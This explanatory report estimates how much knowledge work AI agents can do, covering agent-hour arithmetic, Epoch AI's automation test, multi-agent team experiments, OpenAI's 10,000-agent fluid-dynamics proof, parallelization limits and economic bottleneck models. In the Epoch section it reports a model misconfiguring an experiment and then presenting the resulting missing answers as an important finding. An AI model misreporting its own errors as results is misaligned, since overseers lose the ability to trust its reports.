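Counting hours treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, but agents usually work faster. If they finish a task in a fifth of the time, which is consistent with METR's "several times", agents working as many hours as 140 million people would do the work of 700 million. This assumes the agents' work is as good.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace its own staff by giving six models 11 tasks from its office, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch AI could hand over the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra,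 met 65% of the requirements on average.

Work that meets 65% of the requirements may have much less than 65% of the value of finished work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected the work on every one of these tasks or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Finding and correcting a mistake like that can take longer than fixing a cluttered chart, such as the one Fable 5.1 produced when asked to follow Epoch AI's style.

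The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short, even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. This is a small test at one unusual employer, and its designers also do the jobs being tested. They know well what good work looks like there, but they may be stricter than other managers.

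The Remote Labor Index provides a broader measure, using real freelance projects that somebody paid a professional to do in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. Many of the projects involve drawing, sound or 3D models, which are probably harder for agents than the reading and writing that fills most office jobs. Fable 5 is also no longer the latest model, so 15.8% is likely too low for ordinary desk work today.

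Still, it's useful to see what happens when all these adjustments apply together. The table starts with Epoch AI's range for the best models and makes one change at a time:

| Adjustment | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent agents on all the chips | 33 million | 171 million |
| Only 20% of the compute serves customers | 7 million | 34 million |
| Agents run 168 hours a week instead of 40 | 28 million | 144 million |
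| Agents work five times as fast as people | 139 million | 718 million |
| Clients accept 15.8% of the work | 22 million | 113 million |

The final row is equivalent to between a fifth of America's knowledge workers and slightly more than all of them. If agents ran only during office hours, the total would drop to between 5 and 27 million. If agents used DeepSeek V4 Pro, there would be at least 11 times as many, but the share of acceptable work would probably be lower than 15.8%.

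Multiplying by 15.8% assumes that firms assign work at random and throw away what fails. A sensible firm would give agents only the kinds of work they do well, and nearly all of their output would be useful, but there might not be enough of that work. If agents could do 16% of the work of America's 100 million knowledge workers, that would equal the work of 16 million people. The table's fourth row shows that the chips could run enough agents to do the work of at least 139 million, more than eight times as much. People would still have to do the other 84%.

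In that example, doubling the number of chips would not increase the amount of work agents could take over from people, though cheap agents might also do work that nobody pays for today. A better model would help immediately, because every copy improves at once. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now leave part of that work to the model.

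## How much is gained by adding more agents to the same problem

If a thousand firms each have 200 complaints to sort, a thousand agents can do a thousand times the work of one, because the agents don't need to coordinate. The same is true of a million firms and a million agents, if there are enough chips to run them. Agents working on the same problem, however, have to divide it, wait for one another's results and fit the pieces together, and adding agents may not speed up any of these steps.

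### Amdahl's law

Suppose a market study would take one agent 100 hours. The agent would spend 95 of them reading documents, which any number of agents could share. The other five hours are serial work, because somebody has to decide what to look for before the reading starts and draw conclusions after it ends. With N agents, the study takes

hours = 5 + 95/N

If s is the serial share of a job, here 5%, then N agents finish it faster than one agent by a factor of

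speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This is *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about processors in 1967. As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. When s is 5%, adding agents can't speed the job up by more than a factor of 20.

| Agents | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
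| 1,000 | 5.10 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.00 | 20.0 |

Going from one agent to 100 saves 94 hours, and increasing from 100 to a million saves another 57 minutes. A million agents could finish the job 500,000 times as fast as one agent only if the serial part were no more than about a millionth of the job.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually attempt bigger problems. A firm with 1,000 agents could have them read 1,000 times as many documents and still get its study in 100 hours, if drawing the conclusions took no longer. The study would be far more thorough, though probably not worth 1,000 times as much. To get the study much sooner, the firm would need faster agents. Providers can speed agents up by running fewer of them on each chip, but only to a limit.

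### Duplicates, messages and shared mistakes

Amdahl's law is also optimistic, because it assumes that dividing the work costs nothing and that no two agents do the same thing.

Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem. The chance that at least one of n agents solves it is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 agents and 87% for 200. The second hundred agents add much less than the first because when one of them succeeds, the first hundred have often already solved the problem.

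Duplication can still be worth paying for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) suggested running competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of development, particularly when seeking a large advance. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to back more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. He also found that combining parallel and successive attempts earned even higher profits. This reasoning depends on the projects taking different approaches.

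Copies of one model often take the same approach. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave a branch of their code the same name. In another experiment, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

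If every copy has the same blind spot, 200 attempts are no better than one. On tasks like the ones GPT-5 failed every time in METR's tests, the formula 1 − 0.99^n would greatly overestimate the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds.

Agents can avoid some duplication by telling one another what they are doing, but messages take tokens to write and to read. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and about 50 million for 10,000. Agents can send fewer messages by reporting to a lead agent. If each report is 1,000 tokens long, a lead with a million-token context window can read at most 1,000 reports, so a million agents would need at least two layers of leads. The leads in each layer have to leave things out when they summarise the reports they receive.

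A group can also fail to use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

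### Teams against single agents on equal budgets

Teams usually use more tokens than a single agent, so researchers have to give both the same budget to find out whether teamwork itself helps.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared one agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In the others, a lead agent directed the rest, or the agents debated as equals, or they did some of both. Prompts, tools and total reasoning tokens were the same throughout. The table gives the average success rate over all the models:

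| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second reads company filings and a third looks at the effects on operations, and a lead agent combines what they find. Success was 81% higher with a lead agent than with a single agent.

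The steps in each Minecraft task have to happen in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six pieces of diorite on the grid and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent did anything useful. The team's messages used up tokens it needed for planning, and success fell by 39% to 70%.

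On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They tended not to help on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding. One exception was the office tasks, where agents debating as equals did slightly better than one agent.

The experiment also measured the cost of talking. Teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. For a team of n agents, the fitted formula is

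turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

so doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with a measured 7.2 for one. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little of the budget left for its own reasoning. But the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, which an agent writing 40 tokens a second would use in two minutes. Four agents sharing it have 1,200 tokens each, or about 900 words. Agents with millions of tokens each could probably work in larger teams. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams running the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

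In Kim and colleagues' study, the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent. They also estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked the work, but those figures come from the agents' logs and measure the extra computation used on coordination failures. The separate agents also had no way to choose between their answers, and even a simple vote might have helped.

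*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born. With 1,000 tokens for thinking, the single agent answered 42% correctly on average, and the teams between 33% and 39%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent got 43% and the best team 42%, so most of the gap disappeared once the teams had enough budget to share.

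Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write after reading C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I(Y; M) is the amount of information that the messages carry about the answer. Messages can lose information but can't add any, so an agent that makes perfect use of C should do at least as well as one that sees only M. Real agents don't make perfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a team working in sequence did better than the single agent.

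The theorem assumes that one agent can hold the whole context, which is impossible for a job with a billion tokens of documents. It also leaves out the work needed to derive an answer from that context. For example, a finished proof contains nothing that the axioms didn't already imply, but it can save the reader years of work.

Neither experiment involved a user who could change the task halfway through. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that people who design teams of agents to serve users should have to prove that a team is better than a single agent.

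### When the budget grows with the team

A firm that adds agents usually adds tokens too, so a comparison at equal budgets doesn't show how much more work the firm will get done.

Anthropic tested this on security flaws, which agents can look for separately. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The rate was roughly constant, so there was little sign of diminishing returns over that range. Independent agents, each assigned to part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. They found about a third as many per token, but roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a firm could gain from running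 both.

The results were worse when agents depended on one another's work. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game, and as the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the shared program. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with real sharing of code. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing an agent as CEO made little difference.

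Agents can also crowd one another out. In one run, agents sharing a job queue each requested a turn up to 30 times a second, and the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Better ways of sharing partial results can let a team make good use of much more compute. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents that write programs and prove them correct. For an agent working in sequence, after about 22 calls to the model it was better to start a separate attempt than to continue the first. A team that split the proof into smaller goals and shared its progress reached that point at around 1,200 calls, about 55 times as many.

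Programmers are already working with large teams of agents. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes Grimm, a system at the hedge fund Situational Awareness that runs from two to more than 100 Claude agents, which can talk to one another. The writer, a consultant to the fund, used to manage two or three agents at most and spent much of the time waiting for them. This is one enthusiast's experience, and the fund owns a large stake in Anthropic, which makes Claude.

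### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used far more agents than any of these experiments did to study the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations give an infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents took part, running on a model not available to the public.

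The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. If all 10,000 worked throughout, that comes to

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

or about 100 agent-years of running day and night. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than 420 years to put in as many hours.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages for the run. On average, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model. Each agent sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, which is one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. The team sent fewer than one message for every 18 pairs of agents. So the agents seem to have spent most of their time working separately, which would explain how a team of 10,000 avoided being overwhelmed by its own messages.

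Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's agents used another 170 billion tokens on other famous problems in the same effort.

After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to convert it into a form that a computer could check. If OpenAI had used enough agents to make the search instant, the total time would have fallen from 105 hours to 17, a speed-up of about six times. More agents could shorten the total further only if they could also divide up the conversion.

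The run shows that 10,000 agents can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but it doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI has not published a run with 1,000 agents or with a single agent. The model was also new and, according to OpenAI, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so a much smaller team might have succeeded if given a few more weeks.

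The agents also started from an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, Scientific American reports. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge and had adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work. If a useful hint did reach the agents, they had less to search through than the size of the team suggests.

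### Naam's case against swarms

The futurist Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly helps solve many problems sooner and does much less to help a model solve harder ones. On hard problems, the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam finds that models of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without a breakthrough in dividing up problems.

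Naam also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence about teamwork, because experiments need their own chips and researchers may have used the extra tokens for other things.

The experiments with controlled budgets support Naam on problems whose steps must be done in order. But speed and ability are hard to separate when a search is long enough. If one agent would need a century to find a proof, a team that finds it in four days has in practice solved a problem that the single agent could not. Naam's curves are also uncertain at the scale that matters most, because the chart extends them to a billion agents. Naam admits there is less experimental data than one would like and promises to update as more comes in.

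Noah Smith, who published the essay, doubts that the argument matters much while the underlying models are improving so quickly. Giansiracusa (2026) argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can do together.

Today's teams may also be a poor guide to later ones. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate, whereas most early teams relied on elaborate prompts. Anthropic's results partly fit this prediction. Its prompts for the game made little difference, but the newer models completed far more of their changes, and Mythos 5 was much better than other models at sharing facts within a group.

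### A ceiling that can rise

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, has put the limit on parallel work into a model of economic growth. Conventional models already allow for some duplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the formula

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β makes ideas harder to find as technology advances. With λ at 3/4, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a million times as many researchers speed it up about 32,000 times. The returns diminish, but there is no ceiling.

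Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that adding more agents could speed up research without limit. Trammell gives the example of a factory where engineers are trying to produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. With better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, they could run many tests at once, so the factory could use more engineers.

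Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*, and sets out the theory in the accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. The research effort that counts is

effective effort = the smaller of (raw research effort, what parallelization technology can use)

The law of the minimum also applies to research. If existing tools can support at most 10,000 agents on a problem, a million agents make no faster progress than 10,000. Under the conventional formula with λ at 3/4, they would be 32 times as fast.

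Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. Once AI can do research, the number of researchers could grow so fast that the tools for combining their work become the bottleneck. What happens next depends on how fast those tools improve:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to growth once research is automated |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as conventional models predict |
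| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | It still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may move to a higher rate, but does not keep accelerating |

AI research has steps that no number of agents can skip. When a model is trained, some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Developers couldn't avoid this by trying every possible model at once, because there are too many. A model with 10 trillion one-bit weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all.

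Trammell also gives reasons why agents should be easier to combine than people. A new copy can start with the same context as the others, so nobody has to introduce it to the project. Copies can share code and records of experiments directly, and they are unlikely to leave and found a competitor. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore greatly increase the number that can work together, but "a large jump is not the same as an infinite ceiling". Suppose the ceiling rises to a million agents, and the number of agents grows tenfold a year from 10,000. They would reach the ceiling in two years, and after that progress would depend on how fast people or agents could raise the ceiling.

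Sharing everything makes the copies more alike, which brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Trammell accepts that a team of today's agents is much less varied than a human team, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are far easier to change than brains, so Trammell expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

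Simply mixing existing models has not yet achieved this. In a preliminary web-search test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams whose agents worked as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member.

Nobody knows how many agents can work usefully on one research problem with today's tools. Trammell proposes giving the same task, such as finding ways to train the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of agents for the same length of time. Researchers could then see at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

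## What agents still need from people and the physical world

Even if a team of agents coordinated perfectly and designed a new battery in an afternoon, someone would still have to mix the chemicals, charge and drain the cell a thousand times, and measure how much charge it holds at the end. Agents don't get hungry or tired because they have no bodies, but this also means they depend on people or machines for physical work.

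In construction, too, an agent can draw up plans for a warehouse, order the steel and book the trucks within minutes, but the trucks take as long as ever to arrive, and builders usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its rated strength. Other jobs require legal authority. An agent can draft a contract, but a person or a company has to sign it and pay damages if they break it. The manager's report on complaints goes to the finance department because somebody there will be held responsible if the figures are wrong.

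The legal and organizational limits are easier to change than the physical ones. A parliament could let agents sign contracts, and a firm could drop an approval step tomorrow, but changing rules doesn't make concrete set faster.

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that four things would still limit science if AI did nearly all computer-based research better, faster and more cheaply than people. These are choosing questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and having the authority to act on it. DeBardeleben raises the objection that agents good at reasoning should also make choosing and checking easier. They probably would, but no model can use a measurement that nobody has made.

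### A formula for the ceiling

The air force with too few planes is an extreme case, because no number of extra pilots can replace a plane. Usually one input can replace another to some extent. Careful analysis can save a laboratory some experiments, for instance. Economists often describe this with the formula

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, L is thinking work, and K is everything else, such as laboratories, trucks and people's approval. All three are measured as multiples of today's level, so each starts at 1. The number a is the weight of K, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is 1, a fixed amount of one input can always replace a unit of the other, and lower values make replacement harder.

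Let a be 0.5 and ρ be −0.2, and suppose agents supply a hundred times as much thinking while everything else stays the same. Since 100^(−0.2) is 0.398,

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.398]^(−5) = 0.699^(−5) = 6.0

so a hundred times the thinking gives six times the output. As L grows further, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even unlimited thinking can't raise output more than 32-fold, and getting halfway there takes about 14,000 times as much thinking as today.

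The ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling K would raise it to 64. Extra K also becomes more valuable as thinking becomes abundant. When L is 100, doubling it raises output by 21%, while doubling K raises output by 63%.

The result depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
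| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

When ρ is positive, L^ρ grows without limit as L grows, and so does output. The formula would require dividing by zero at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches zero it approaches K^a × L^(1−a), which also grows without limit. When ρ is very negative, output is close to the smaller of K and L, as in Liebig's law of the minimum.

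A ceiling may also be too high to matter. If ρ is −0.01, the ceiling is 2^100, a number with 31 digits. In practice, how fast the gains shrink matters more than whether a ceiling exists.

### Whether chips hold back AI research

People have argued most about ρ for AI research. Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If L is agents' thinking and K is the compute for experiments, ρ determines how much faster AI could improve on a fixed stock of chips, and so whether an intelligence explosion could happen without new hardware.

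Epoch AI illustrated the sceptical case with figures from American manufacturing. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative. One estimate of σ between labour and capital in manufacturing is 0.7, so ρ is about −0.4. If AI research were similar, unlimited agents could make it at most six times as fast.

Tom Davidson, who made the 2023 forecast of GPT copies, disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He says that estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. But these estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas agents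 might become smarter and faster as well. Eight AI researchers in a survey Davidson cites guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.

Davidson also argues that the input that matters is experiments rather than chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so K doesn't stay fixed. A sceptic could say that only experiments nearly as large as the newest models count. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace over the past ten years, even though such experiments became rarer as the largest training runs outgrew the supply of chips. This isn't conclusive, because AI companies also hired many more researchers in those years, who may have made up for the missing experiments.

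Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a shortage of compute slows an intelligence explosion only in its later stages. The exact value still matters fairly early. With a thousand times as much thinking, the formula gives a 10-fold speed-up if ρ is −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up if it is 0. Davidson very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that better software could have the same effect as at least 100,000 times as much training compute within a year, without new hardware.

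Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, firms should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.61 and no ceiling.

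Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

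We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the compute each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but Davidson thinks it fell. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio did change. The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ dropped from above 1 to 0.89.

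In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where agents do much of the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but Cotra (2026) summarises the public findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and METR thinks AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

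Cotra uses this to estimate how much extra thinking was done. Because better algorithms are only part of progress, they must have been arriving two to three times as fast as before. If thinking and experiments matter equally and ρ is 0, output grows with the square root of L, so researchers must have worked four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

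Roughly ten times the thinking seems to have doubled the rate of progress. That is a large loss between thinking and progress, but we can't infer ρ from it, because Cotra assumed that ρ was 0. With ρ at −0.2, the range of four to nine would become 4.5 to 12, and even with manufacturing's −0.4 it would be 5 to 22. All three ranges are compatible with what the staff report. The three values of ρ give clearly different predictions only when thinking has grown much more than tenfold.

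The number a can change too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets the same chips do more research. In the simple formula, this raises L, which can never lift output past the ceiling. Better technology also shrinks the share of tasks that need a person, which resembles a fall in a and so raises the ceiling. With ρ at −0.2, halving a from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024.

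### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the American economy. It models production as many tasks with σ below 1 and calls them *weak links*, because each one is essential and the scarcest hold back the rest. If software makes up 2% of the economy and ρ is −1, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%, to 1/0.98 of its present level.

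According to Jones and Tonetti, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But 87% of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. Running more copies of the same agent is like speeding up machines at their old tasks, so by this reasoning it should matter less than a model that can do new kinds of work.

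These numbers are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy could reach infinity, so this result means only that growth exceeds anything the model can describe. In that scenario, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links. The theory therefore predicts that weak links will delay explosive growth for a long time but won't prevent it, as long as machines can eventually do everything.

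Critics mostly dispute the length of the delay. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. We can't tell from past data how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. Agents have improved a lot since the simulations of March 2026, so the slow scenario now looks less likely.

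### Ideas that wait for a laboratory

If agents make it easier to come up with hypotheses but not to test them, untested hypotheses should pile up. A laboratory that produces 10 hypotheses a month and tests 8 adds 2 a month to its backlog. If agents double the number of hypotheses and the laboratory still tests 8, the backlog grows by 12 a month.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output.

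The scientists estimated their own time savings and backlogs, and nobody measured either. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a scientist with more ideas can choose better ones to test. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the same study found AI less helpful in the laboratory.

The work left to scientists also appears to limit how much agents can speed up research. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 sessions. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), it estimates that AI, used to the full, could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If that median share fell to zero and nothing else changed, a scientist could do 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6, times as many studies. More agents wouldn't raise that number, because the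 scientist would still have to work the other 62% of the hours.

Some fields gain more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the gain with current technology at about twofold in computational fields and gives the study's highest estimate as 16-fold, while laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

### How many agents one person can direct

OpenAI's staff can use more agents than almost anyone, so their use suggests what happens when money and chips are less of a constraint. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, the heaviest 1% of the company's daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to seven or eight agents running at once through an eight-hour day. The median researcher used 56 times as many tokens in June as in November, and the median member of the legal department used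 13 times as many.

The typical ratio is lower. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At eight hours per agent-workday, that is about 25 agent-hours per person per working day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also given its researchers much more compute.

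Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the agents may have done somewhat better or worse than the charts suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

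Agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to figures OpenAI published in November (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. The researchers who spend the most on coding agents use up to $23,000 of compute a day. At $10 an hour, as in the earlier example, that would run about 96 agents around the clock, though OpenAI's researchers probably use more expensive models.

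Nobody can read everything that 96 agents write, so the time people spend on each task sets a ceiling of its own:

most work per person = length of task / human time per task

where the length is again the time a person would need. Take a three-hour task. Suppose that the 54% of tasks which agents can't finish alone each take someone half an hour to put right, and that every result takes 15 minutes to check. The average is 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.52 hours, so one person can get through at most 3/0.52, or about six, times as much work as before. Hiring more agents doesn't change this. If agents finished every task alone, the multiple would rise to 12, and if people then checked only one result in ten, it would be 120.

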